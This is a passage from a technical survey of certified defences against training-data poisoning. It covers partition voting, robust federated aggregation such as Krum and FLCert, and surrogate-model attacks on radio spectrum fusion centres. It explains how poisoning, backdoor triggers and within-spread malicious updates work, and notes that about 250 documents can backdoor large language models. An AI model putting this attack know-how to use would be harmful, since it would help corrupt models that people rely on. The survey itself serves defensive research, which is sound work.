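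Partition voting achieves this rate with about 7ηN parts, or seven for each poisoned example. If 0.1 per cent of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the data is split into 350 parts of about 143 examples each, and the 50 poisoned examples can affect at most one model in seven.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) solved the case in which even the best classifier makes some errors. The lowest extra error that a learner can guarantee is about √(dη), and achieving it requires random numbers. When the labels are almost evenly split, an attacker who knows the true answer can make a fixed rule predict the wrong one by changing a few examples. A few changes cannot reliably flip the prediction of a learner that takes the majority in a small random sample. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the random numbers.

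Without poisoning, N examples give an error of about d/N when a perfect classifier exists and an extra error of about √(d/N) when it does not. When a share η of the dataset is poisoned, the corresponding worst-case errors are about dη and √(dη), roughly what 1/η clean examples would give, however large the dataset is. With 1 per cent poison, a million examples give about the same guarantee as 100 clean ones.

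### One poisoned dataset and many inputs

The conjecture concerns one input at a time, and N/n can greatly overstate the danger to overall accuracy. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that averaging over inputs gives too pessimistic an estimate for a whole test set. Certified accuracy is too pessimistic for the same reason, they argue, because both measures allow each input its own poisoned dataset.

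The two proved tasks differ in how many predictions one attack can overturn. When the learner only has to match labels to clusters, swapping "cat" and "dog" overturns the predictions for every cat and every dog. When it has to memorise 1,000 unrelated inputs, the 50 changes that overturn one prediction do not affect the other 999, so an attacker would have to corrupt most of the dataset to overturn most predictions. The conjecture gives a similar kind of ceiling for each input in both tasks, but it does not cover how many inputs one attack can affect. Wang and colleagues deliberately stated it for individual inputs, because the individual ceilings determine their distribution over a test set, while an average does not reveal which inputs are vulnerable.

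Suya and colleagues support their objection with attacks on overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images, a vote over 500 parts has a certified accuracy of zero against 250 changes, or 0.5 per cent of the data. Yet the strongest attack they cite, with 3 per cent poison, only reduced the accuracy of a single undefended network from 95 to 81 per cent. On handwritten digits, a vote over 1,200 parts had a certified accuracy of zero at 1 per cent poison, while 3 per cent poison reduced an undefended network's accuracy from over 99 to about 90 per cent.

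These zeros are partly a result of the voting method, because a vote of 500 models can never certify more than 250 changes, however little damage an attacker could do. The attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage. Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that an undiscovered attack could reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with 0.5 per cent poison, but they have no proof.

They also point out that n is usually unknown and leaves out some of what determines an attack's strength. In one experiment, they added 3 per cent poison to the training data of a linear classifier that told ones from sevens. The error rose by 2.2 percentage points when poisoned pixels had to stay within the normal range, and by 4.4 points when they could be three times as bright. The clean data, and therefore n, were the same both times. N/n alone therefore cannot predict how well a particular classifier will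 resist poisoning, although this does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns the best possible defence.

### What small parts cost on ImageNet

Certifying larger radii requires splitting the training data into smaller parts, which lowers accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this loss on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. They reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. The table adds the largest possible radius for each number of parts, which a unanimous vote would give.

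| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Accuracy of one base classifier (%) | Largest possible radius | Total training time (hours) | Time to classify 50,000 images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.53 | 52.53 | 0 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 427,000 | 35.92 | 32.88 | 1 | 3.7 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 32.06 | 24.02 | 2 | 3.3 | 29.9 |
| 7 | 183,000 | 25.96 | 18.56 | 3 | 3.0 | 44.7 |
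| 9 | 142,000 | 23.57 | 15.40 | 4 | 2.9 | 56.0 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 18.29 | 10.93 | 8 | 2.9 | 77.9 |

Splitting the training set into sixteen parts lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points, and the defence can then never certify robustness to more than eight changes in over a million images. The smaller size of the base networks explains little of this loss. With four parts, each network is half as wide as the original, but a network of that width trained on all the images is still right 50.72 per cent of the time.

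Voting among thousands of weak models was accurate on handwritten digits, but on ImageNet voting adds only three to eight points to the accuracy of a single base classifier. Wang and Feizi therefore advise defenders to train one model on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until its accuracy is no longer acceptable. The largest practical number of parts is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples the model needs, which is N/n again, with n now measured for the whole task.

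The training data can be split into more parts when the task is easier. If an answer counts as correct whenever the true class is among the 100 highest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, accuracy falls only from 97.03 per cent with one model to 83.17 per cent with sixteen.

Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. Splitting the data doesn't by itself increase the total training time, because each model sees only its own part. But every model must process every new input, so sixteen full-sized models would take sixteen times as long to classify it as one would. Wang and Feizi divide the width of each network by the square root of the number of parts. Since computation grows roughly with the square of the width, sixteen narrow networks should take about as long as one wide one. In practice they took almost six times as long as the wide one, because computation falls more slowly in some layers,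 such as the final one with its 1,000 outputs. Total training time fell by nearly half.

The vote also protected against some attacks well beyond the certified radius. Wang and Feizi added a black patch to some training images and relabelled them as a target class. With a one-pixel patch on 3,843 images, the backdoor worked 80.89 per cent of the time against a single model and 2.13 per cent against a vote of sixteen. With a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 32 images, it worked 70.27 per cent of the time against the single model and 22.51 per cent against the vote. With the larger patch on 384 images, it worked more than 97 per cent of the time against both.

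Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples in each part but leaves their percentage about the same, so it helps only if an attack needs a certain number of them to work. Backdoors in language models seem to have this property. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had over 20 times more training data. Dividing 250 documents among 20 models would give each about 12, which is probably too few. But each model would also have only a twentieth of the text to learn from.

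### Learning more from each example

If N/n sets the limit, a defender can raise it by finding a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which creates varied copies of each training image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. The new base classifiers matched the accuracy of the old ones with about half as many images on CIFAR-10, and with between a quarter and a third as many on German traffic signs. This allowed the defence to use more parts. At similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. The new classifiers were also trained with smaller batches and three to five times as many passes through their data, so augmentation may not account for all of the gain.

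Pretrained features can reduce n much further, as the label-only version of Levine and Feizi's method showed on CIFAR-10. The task then resembles the proved case in which the learner only has to match labels to clusters. Better features can also make classifiers trained on large parts robust, so *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* could certify more label flips with ten parts than with 1,000.

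Both results assume that the unlabelled images are trustworthy. A defender who fears inserted images can instead take features from a network that someone else trained on other data. Suya and colleagues note that if the defender keeps this network fixed, it does not depend on poisoned examples in the defender's own training set.

But the certificate then doesn't cover the data used to train the network. Many large pretrained models learn from text or images from the web, where an attacker may be able to plant material. A backdoor introduced this way could affect every vote without any change to the defender's own data.

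Hand-designed features avoid this risk because they have no training data. Wang and colleagues tried one such method, which describes an image by the directions of its edges. Each base classifier compared a new image with similar training images and abstained if none was close enough. This made partition voting about as robust as an earlier nearest-neighbour defence, which had tolerated far more poison than ordinary partition voting, but only when the defender could accept low accuracy on clean data.

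## How many malicious participants can joint model training tolerate?

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it to predict the next word that people will type on Android phones. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes three steps in each round of training. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

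In joint training, the corruption budget has to be measured in participants instead of examples. A malicious participant can poison all its own data, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers, so a certificate against 100 poisoned examples may not cover even one participant. The attacker also does not have to take over real devices, because one powerful computer can pose as many phones.

### Why a mean fails and a median does not

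Suppose five participants each send one number, and the four honest ones send 9, 10, 11 and 13. If the server takes the mean, the fifth participant can choose the result. To make the mean −100, it sends −543, so that the five numbers add up to −500. The median, the middle number after sorting, would be 10 in this case, and it stays between 10 and 11 whatever the fifth participant sends.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that every weighted sum has the same weakness as the mean. If update V_i has weight λ_i, the last of N participants can force any result U by sending

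V_N = (U − Σ λ_i V_i) / λ_N

where the sum runs over the other participants. This requires knowing the other updates, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does.

If two of the five participants are malicious, the median still lies within the range of the honest numbers, but three malicious participants can set it to any value.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A real update contains one number for each model parameter, often millions in all. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the participants' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed share of the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest. With a share of 20 per cent, the server in the example discards −543 and 13 and averages 9, 10 and 11. The share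 discarded at each end must be at least as large as the share of malicious participants, or an extreme value could enter the average.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects one whole update, the one with the lowest score. With N participants, of whom up to f are malicious, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours. In the example, N = 5 and f = 1, so two neighbours count. Krum selects 10, which has the lowest score, 1² + 1² = 2. The scores are 5 for both 9 and 11, 13 for 13, and more than 600,000 for −543.

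Krum scores each update by its distances to the nearest other updates and ignores the distant ones. If it added up the distances to all the others, two malicious participants could get a harmful update chosen. One could send an extreme update that pulls the average far away, and the other could send that average, which always has the smallest total of squared distances.

### What the theorems guarantee

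Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < N, which allows at most 48 malicious participants out of 100. It also requires the honest updates to be independent estimates of the same true gradient, and to agree closely. For 20 malicious participants out of 100, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error of an honest update to be less than 1/36 of the true gradient's length. If the typical error of a single example's gradient is as large as the true gradient's length, each honest participant has to average over more than 1,300 examples in every round. The condition becomes harder to meet as training nears an optimum, because the true gradient shrinks.

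When these conditions hold, the selected update points in roughly the right direction on average. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) states that the gradients therefore converge to zero, so training settles where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss. A neural network has many such points, and the theorem does not establish which one training will reach. The same paper shows that Krum's guarantee fails when the corruption affects different parameters in different participants' updates. Krum must select a whole update, and every update may be partly corrupted, whereas a coordinate-wise median needs only an honest majority for each parameter.

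Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameters and the best possible ones. If a share α of N participants is malicious and each participant has n examples, the error of the trimmed mean is on the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nN)

The median has an extra term of 1/n. With 100 participants and 10,000 examples each, the second term is 0.001, and if 10 per cent of the participants are malicious, they add another 0.001. Recruiting more participants reduces only the second term. For strongly convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, no method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

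The analysis assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, and the simple formula omits the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about the honest gradients, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can exceed the optimum by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The paper proposes other estimators that avoid this factor.

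None of these theorems certifies a prediction. Suppose a linear model approves a loan when the applicant's score is above zero, and the applicant's features form a vector of length 1. Moving the parameters by a distance of 0.1 can change the score by 0.1, enough to reverse any decision whose score is less than 0.1 from zero. The error rates also omit constants, so a bank could not use them to calculate how far its model might have moved. Cao, Jia and Gong note that nobody knows whether these rules have certified accuracy above zero when even one participant is malicious.

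### Attacks within the honest spread

An attacker who cannot use extreme values can still do harm with values that look ordinary. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack that makes limited changes to many parameters, either to disrupt training or to plant a backdoor, and reported that it evaded all existing defences. Small changes add up in a large model. If each of a million parameters moves by 0.001, the model moves a distance of √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1.

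*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which malicious participants choose updates that push the model in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise take. In the strongest version, they know everything about the training. The attacks substantially increased the error rates of four supposedly robust methods on four datasets. The paper also tested two defences that discard updates if they worsen the model's error or loss on the server's own validation data. One worked well in some cases, but in others neither was good enough.

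These attacks do not contradict the theorems, which allow more error when honest updates vary more. Honest updates vary a lot when participants have little data or when their data differ. Suppose five honest participants send 0, 0, 0, 8 and 9 for one parameter, where the last two values are higher because those participants write in a different language. The median is 0, which ignores the 8 and the 9. If two malicious participants join and each send 8, the median becomes 8, although they only sent the same value as an honest participant.

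*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) cites two defenses against such attacks that try to reduce this spread before the server applies its rule. The first averages each participant's updates over several rounds, which cancels much of the random variation but leaves a steady malicious push. The second, designed for participants whose data differ, puts updates into small random buckets and averages each bucket. The bucket averages differ less than the individual updates, but one malicious participant spoils a whole bucket. With buckets of two, if 10 per cent of participants are malicious, they can spoil up to 20 per cent of the buckets.

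Adaptive attacks have continued to defeat robust aggregation rules. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems that protect privacy by adding noise to what each participant sends. Its attack optimises malicious updates under constraints that help them pass the server's checks. In tests on three datasets, the attack either destabilised training or significantly reduced accuracy. The attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) uses feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance between doing damage and avoiding detection during training.

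### Voting over groups of participants

A vote over separately trained models can certify predictions here too, provided that each participant can influence only some of the models. Cao, Jia and Gong select k of the N participants at random, train a model with that group alone, and repeat this many times. Their budget allows f participants to behave in any way throughout training. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, the decision is certified when

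p₁ − p₂ > 2 − 2 × C(N − f, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from N. The fraction is the share of groups with no malicious member.

The main experiment divided the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST among 1,000 participants and trained 500 models, each on the data of a group of ten. With 20 malicious participants, 81.6 per cent of all possible groups contain none of them, so the vote margin must exceed 36.7 percentage points for a prediction to be certified. Certified accuracy was 88 per cent. An ordinary model, trained by averaging all the updates, has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious participant.

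Certified accuracy for the vote reached zero at 61 malicious participants. Even if all 500 models agree, the defender can conclude only that the winner's true share is at least 96.8 per cent, after allowing for sampling error across 10,000 test images. Under the formula, that share is enough to certify against at most 60 malicious participants.

A smaller experiment used motion data from the phones of 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. The participants form only 435 pairs, so the researchers could train a model for every pair and avoid sampling error. Some predictions remained certified with eight malicious participants, the most the formula allows for pairs.

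*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version with separate groups. The server assigns each participant to one group by hashing their user ID. IDs are fixed at registration, so participants cannot change groups later, and a malicious participant can change at most one vote. As in partition voting, the certified radius is half the vote margin, rounded down after the correction for ties, but here it counts participants.

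With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, FLCert certified 81 per cent of the test digits against 100 malicious participants when the images were spread evenly, and 74 per cent when half the images of each digit went to a particular tenth of the participants. An average group has two members and about 120 images, which is enough for a useful model only because digits are easy to recognise.

Grouping data by source makes a large difference. One hundred participants hold about 6,000 images, or 10 per cent of the training set. Levine and Feizi's median certificate on the same digits covered 509 insertions or removals. Replacing one participant's 60 images takes 60 removals and 60 insertions, so that certificate would cover only four participants, and only if they poisoned their data without falsifying their updates.

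Voting need not require more work from participants than ordinary federated learning, since each trains with only one group. Keeping their work at that level lowered certified accuracy in the uneven setting from 74 to 73 per cent. The server, however, must store 500 models and run every new input through all of them.

The groups can use any training method, including the robust rules. In a test with 200 groups, the median and the trimmed mean gave about the same certified accuracy as plain averaging, while Krum did worse because it learns from only one update per round. The proof doesn't take a rule's robustness into account, because it assumes that one malicious participant controls the group's model. Against known attacks, a single model generally did as well as the vote or better when few participants were malicious, but the vote did better when many were.

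The certificate can also cover a backdoor if the defender calculates it for the input with the trigger added. Certified accuracy on such inputs was similar, because small triggers rarely affect a cleanly trained model. A more serious limitation is that every fake account counts toward the number of malicious participants the certificate can tolerate. A radius of 100 participants offers little protection if an attacker can register 10,000 phones, so the operator needs another way to limit registrations.

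### Clipping and smoothing one model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single model, which avoids the heavy computation of training hundreds. After each round, the server scales down the model's parameter vector if its norm exceeds a limit ρ, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and classifies each input by a vote among them.

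The budget is much narrower than in group voting. All R malicious participants attack together in a single round. They train on examples that contain a backdoor trigger and multiply their updates by a factor γ before sending them. The certificate limits the size of the trigger, measured as the distance between a clean example and its altered version. If the attackers are identical, the certified size is

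RAD = σ √(−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)) / (√2 × R × L × a × √Π)

Here a is the product of an attacker's weight in the average, the number of local training steps, the learning rate, the poisoned share of each batch, and γ. L limits how strongly a change in an example can change its gradient. Π is the product of 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 over the later clean rounds, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

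In the digit experiment, 20 participants each took 30 local steps per round. One attacker poisoned 5 per cent of its examples and multiplied its update by ten. If the vote shares are 70 and 10 per cent, the formula gives a certified size of about 1.3, slightly more than turning one pixel from black to white. With two attackers, the certified size falls to about 0.64.

In theory, the certified size grows without limit as more clean rounds follow the attack, because every factor in Π is below 1. But in this experiment ρ was at least 200 times σ, so each factor was so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The largest certified size therefore did not grow with more training. More noise would help, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that it visibly reduces accuracy.

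The proof also requires a convex loss, and the experiments used only logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In FLCert's comparison, CRFL has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious participant, because that participant may change its data by any amount. The two methods therefore certify against different attacks, and CRFL's certificates are useful only to an operator with reason to believe that triggers will be small.

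### Certificates from participant-level privacy

Differential privacy allows arbitrary behaviour again. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, apply it to whole participants instead of single records. The server limits the length of each update and adds noise to their sum, as DP-SGD does with single examples. If this makes training (ε, δ)-private for any one participant, a prediction is safe from any number of malicious participants below

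K = (1/2ε) × ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

F₁ and F₂ are the average confidence in the top two classes over many training runs. The server must be honest and apply the limit and the noise itself.

The researchers tested this with 200 participants and a model that classified handwritten digits as zero or one. At the best setting, ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the model was 97 per cent accurate without an attack. If the average confidence is 99 per cent for one digit and 1 per cent for the other, K is 3.4, so the certificate covers three malicious participants. Complete confidence would raise K to only 4.5, which is consistent with the experiment's maximum of about four.

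Stronger privacy does not always increase K, the number of malicious participants that training can tolerate. A smaller ε increases K if confidence stays the same, but it requires more noise, which makes the model less confident. K also fell when participants' data differed, because this too made the model less confident. Estimating the average confidence took 1,000 trained models, and each of them uses the private data again, so the privacy guarantee for the whole set is much weaker than for a single model.

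The table compares the results on handwritten digits. The private method had the easier task of telling two digits apart.

| Method | What malicious participants may do | Models trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of ten | Anything | 500 | 88% certified accuracy with 20 of 1,000 malicious |
| FLCert, separate groups | Anything | 500 | 81% certified accuracy with 100 of 1,000 malicious |
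| CRFL | Add a small trigger and enlarge their updates in one round | 1 | Certifies a trigger size, not a number of participants |
| Participant-level privacy | Anything | 1,000 | At most about 4 of 200 malicious |

### Developments since 2022

The certified numbers for federated learning seem to have changed little since FLCert. Rose and Oprea's more recent framework covers central training and counts altered examples. Their overview of related work mentions one federated study, by Xie and colleagues, on privacy, but this is weak evidence because federated learning is not their subject. The 2025 attacks described above target robust aggregation, and no attack within the budget can overturn a certified vote.

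A server could also learn its aggregation rule from data instead of using a fixed one such as the median. FLCert's proof would still hold, because it applies to any training method within a group that always produces the same model from the same participants. But the rule must not learn from updates in other groups, because the groups' models would then no longer be separate.

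## How does an attacker learn a fusion centre's decision rule?

A fusion centre can keep its decision rule secret, but it has to announce its decisions, because the radios need to know whether they may transmit. Luo and colleagues showed with their Learning-Evaluation-Beating (LEB) attack that an attacker who controls a few of the radios can learn enough from these announcements to choose effective false reports. The attacker trains a surrogate model to predict the fusion centre's decisions, then looks for reports that change the surrogate's prediction. These reports often change the real decision too.

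### What the attacker can see

An attacker who controls eight of the twenty campus radios knows their power readings in each 30-second time slot and can replace them with any others. The attacker also hears the fusion centre's announced decision, but does not know what the honest radios report, how many there are, or which rule and detection methods the centre uses.

This is enough to build a training set. Each slot provides one example, with the attacker's own measurements as the input and the announced decision as the label. After listening to one channel for an hour, the attacker has 120 labelled examples and has sent no false reports.

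Many earlier detection methods assumed that attackers follow a fixed strategy, which leaves a recognisable pattern in their reports. Detection is also difficult because honest measurements vary. In a public dataset from Atlanta, the strength of one TV channel ranged from −45 to −100 decibel-milliwatts across 5,282 locations. In separate measurements over 100 hours, Luo and colleagues found that the distribution of signal strengths changed from one 20-hour period to the next. A detector that treated every departure from past behaviour as an attack would flag many honest radios, and an attacker's small changes can pass as normal variation.

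### The three steps

In the learning step, the attacker trains several kinds of model on the examples collected so far, because it does not know what kind of rule it is copying and no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Luo and colleagues used six standard algorithms, including a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. All six can learn from each new slot without retraining from scratch.

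In the evaluation step, the attacker decides whether to attack. It tracks each model's internal accuracy, which is the share of past slots in which the model's prediction matched the announced decision. If the most accurate model scores above a threshold, normally 85 per cent, the attacker uses that model as its surrogate. Otherwise, its radios report their true measurements, which also protects them against detection methods that give each radio a trust score based on its record.

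In the beating step, the attacker looks for the smallest change to its reports that would flip the surrogate's prediction. If a is the list of true measurements, δ the list of changes and S the surrogate, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to S(a + δ) ≠ S(a)

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, and every altered report must stay within a plausible range. The search is easy with power readings because higher values nearly always indicate "busy" and lower ones "free", so the attacker knows whether to raise or lower them. Sometimes no change within the permitted range flips the prediction.

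A smaller change makes the false reports look less like outliers. But a change that barely flips the surrogate's decision may be too small to flip the fusion centre's.

### Why a partial copy can be enough

Luo and colleagues rely on a property of machine learning called transferability. Inputs designed to fool one model often fool other models trained for the same task, even if those models have a different structure or learned from different data. In spectrum sensing, any sensible rule treats high power as evidence that a channel is busy, so the direction in which reports must move to change the decision is likely to be the same for the surrogate and the real rule, even if the distance differs.

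A partial view can be enough because all the radios listen for the same broadcaster. When it starts transmitting, their readings tend to rise together, so the attacker's eight readings contain much of the information in the other twelve.

However, predicting a decision is different from influencing it. Suppose eight rooftop radios each read 10 when a channel is busy, while twelve indoor radios, which barely pick up the signal, each read 1. All twenty read 0 when the channel is free. A support vector machine trained on these readings gives each rooftop radio ten times the weight of an indoor one. With weights of 10 and 1, the weighted total is 812 for a busy channel and 0 for a free one, so the boundary lies halfway, at 406.

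An attacker who controls the eight rooftop radios learns a surrogate with its boundary at a reading of 5. The real decision flips when the eight reports fall below about 4.9, so the attacker can succeed by lowering its reports slightly past the surrogate's boundary. If the attacker controls eight of the indoor radios, its surrogate has a boundary at 0.5 and also predicts every decision correctly. But the honest radios now contribute 804 to the total, and the attacker would have to report readings of about −50 to bring the total below 406. No true reading is below 0, so a simple range check would stop this attack.

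Internal accuracy is the same in both cases because it measures only how well the attacker's readings predict the decision. It can also be misleading when a channel is almost always busy. A model that always predicts "busy" would then score well, but no change to the reports could flip its output.

### The campus experiment

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on 100 hours of recordings of 22 TV channels made by the twenty campus radios. The fusion rule was a support vector machine trained on the first five hours, and they combined it with each of eight existing detection methods in turn. Four of the methods detected statistical outliers, three used machine learning to find unusual radios, and one kept trust scores.

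They report two measures of damage. The success ratio is the share of attempted attacks that cause a wrong decision. The disruption ratio is the number of these wrong decisions divided by the total number of time slots, including those in which the attacker does nothing. If an attacker acts in 600 of 1,000 slots and succeeds in 480, the success ratio is 80 per cent and the disruption ratio is 48 per cent.

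With eight compromised radios, the success ratio was between 71 and 90 per cent, depending on the detection method. The table shows how the disruption ratio changed with the number of compromised radios, which the researchers chose at random.

| Compromised radios (of 20) | Average disruption ratio (%) | Range across the eight detection methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6–11 |
| 3 | 19 | 15–23 |
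| 5 | 34 | 24–45 |
| 7 | 42 | 36–51 |
| 8 | 63 | 45–80 |
| 10 | 72 | 60–86 |

Even three radios, or 15 per cent of the network, could make the fusion centre wrong in nearly a fifth of all slots. The largest increase comes between seven and eight radios, but Luo and colleagues do not explain it. They chose the radios at random, so the increase may partly reflect which ones they chose.

With eight compromised radios, trust scores limited disruption to 45 per cent, the lowest of the eight defences. The three machine-learning detectors did worst, at 76 to 80 per cent. They rely on malicious data looking different from honest data, and the attack minimises that difference.

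A majority vote would probably have resisted the attack better. If 12 honest radios all report "busy", 8 false votes for "free" cannot outvote them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but cite earlier findings that majority voting performs poorly as a fusion rule. They chose a support vector machine because it is accurate and widely used.

### How accuracy and location affect the attack

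The threshold for internal accuracy determines how cautious the attacker is. When Luo and colleagues set it at 70 per cent or lower, about half of all attempts succeeded. Raising it increased the success ratio, because the attacker then acted only when its surrogate had been more accurate.

The disruption ratio rose with the threshold up to about 85 per cent, the setting used in the main experiment, and then fell. With a low threshold, the attacker acts often but fails often, and its activity is more likely to trigger the detection methods. With a threshold close to 100 per cent, it hardly ever acts. An operator who looked only at success ratios would think the most cautious attacker was the most dangerous, although it might cause almost no wrong decisions.

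The location of the compromised radios mattered about as much as their number. Five on the roof disrupted 43 per cent of slots on average, five chosen at random disrupted 34 per cent, and five inside the building disrupted 17 per cent. This fits the invented example above, in which the rooftop radios had far more influence on the rule than the indoor ones. When the fusion rule gives radios unequal weights, an attacker's strength therefore depends on which radios are compromised as well as how many.

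### Reading the headline figures

Several of the paper's prominent figures look inconsistent because they come from different set-ups. The abstract gives a success ratio of up to 82 per cent without specifying the set-up. In the main experiment, with eight compromised radios, the success ratio was 71 to 90 per cent. In a comparison with three older attacks, where the fusion centre used the support vector machine without a separate detection method, the success ratio was 95 per cent and the disruption ratio 85 per cent. The average disruption of 63 per cent in the table above also involves eight radios, but includes the effect of the detection methods.

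The best older attack in the comparison, in which compromised radios coordinate their false reports, had a success ratio and a disruption ratio of 84 per cent. With learning, LEB raised the success ratio by 11 percentage points but the disruption ratio by only one. Its two ratios imply that it attacked in about 89 per cent of slots, so it caused slightly more wrong decisions with fewer attempts. Fewer failed attempts should make an attacker harder to notice, although this comparison did not include a separate detector.

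Luo and colleagues say that their attack comes with no guarantee. Its performance could change with another dataset, and they have no theory that predicts when it will work. They also leave open how many models the attacker should train and which kinds. Most of the models needed about 500 slots before their accuracy settled, which is more than four hours at 30 seconds per slot.

All 20 radios were also in or on a single building of about 115 by 70 metres. Radios spread across a city would receive less similar signals from the same broadcaster, which could make the honest reports harder to predict.

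### Attacks on the training data of spectrum classifiers

LEB never changes the fusion rule. Luo and colleagues point out that LEB cannot alter the support vector machine's parameters. A certificate against poisoned examples therefore does not cover this attack, however large the certified radius.

The trust-based method is a partial exception because it adjusts the radios' weights as reports arrive, so false reports can affect later decisions as well as the current one. The same can happen when operators retrain the rule on recent reports.

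Papers on radio do not always distinguish the two kinds of corruption. The 2024 review *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks* describes "spectrum data poisoning" both as adding points during training and as sending false sensing data for a short time. To know whether a certificate applies, a reader has to check what the attacker changes.

*Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor attack, which changes the training data. The target is a neural network that decides whether a signal is present from the measurements of one receiver with several antennas, so there are no reports from separate radios to combine. The attacker designs a weak, noise-like radio waveform and adds poisoned examples to the training set. The attacker labels these examples "no signal" if they contain the waveform and a real signal,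 and "signal" if they contain only the waveform. The network learns to give the wrong answer when the waveform is present, so the attacker can later cause errors by transmitting it.

In simulations with a fairly strong signal, the network was right 92 per cent of the time without an attack. The combined attack reduced this to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers. When the waveform had half the strength needed for this, the combined attack did no better than a simple standard attack without poisoning, and it did worse against weak signals.

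The poisoning also helped the attack transfer to other networks. When Liu and colleagues tried standard attacks designed for one network on others, the attacks lost most of their effect, whereas the poisoned attack remained as strong or became stronger. They attribute this difference to the data. A surrogate attack depends on two separately trained models having similar decision boundaries, but poisoned data can create the same false association in any model trained on it.

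An attacker may not need access to the stored training data. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The attacker alters some of the symbols it transmits so that its power amplifier distorts the signal in a particular way. If the receiver's operator collects these transmissions as training data, the distortion becomes a trigger, which the attacker can reproduce once the trained network is in use.

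Surrogates can also help with poisoning. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) uses transfer to poison receivers that continue learning while they operate. According to its review of earlier work, most studies of attacks on deep learning in wireless communications had focused on decision-time attacks.

### What surrogate attacks have shown since

Learned fusion rules have become more varied since the campus experiment. In *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive and Intelligent Wireless Networks*, Yi and Liang (2026) describe rules based on several kinds of neural network, including some that model relationships between neighbouring radios. They still list false reports and data poisoning among the open problems.

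*Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up, by a team that overlaps with the original one. The team again used measurements from 20 places on a campus, but with a neural network as the fusion rule. The network classified all 80,000 test inputs correctly when there was no attack. With seven compromised radios, attacks succeeded between 9 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on how the attacker calculated the false reports.

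These ratios are well below the 71 to 90 per cent of the earlier experiment, but the fusion rule and the number of compromised radios both differ, so the results do not show that neural networks resist the attack better. The later results also show that success can depend heavily on how the attacker chooses false reports. Luo and colleagues had found similar success ratios for their own method and six others. In the later experiment, two of those six differed widely, with the elastic-net method succeeding 9 per cent of the time and DeepFool 57 per cent.

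Zhao and colleagues compared five groups of four compromised radios and again found that the attack's success clearly depended on the radios' location. The groups that did the most damage were also the easiest to detect.

#### When the attacker sees the whole input

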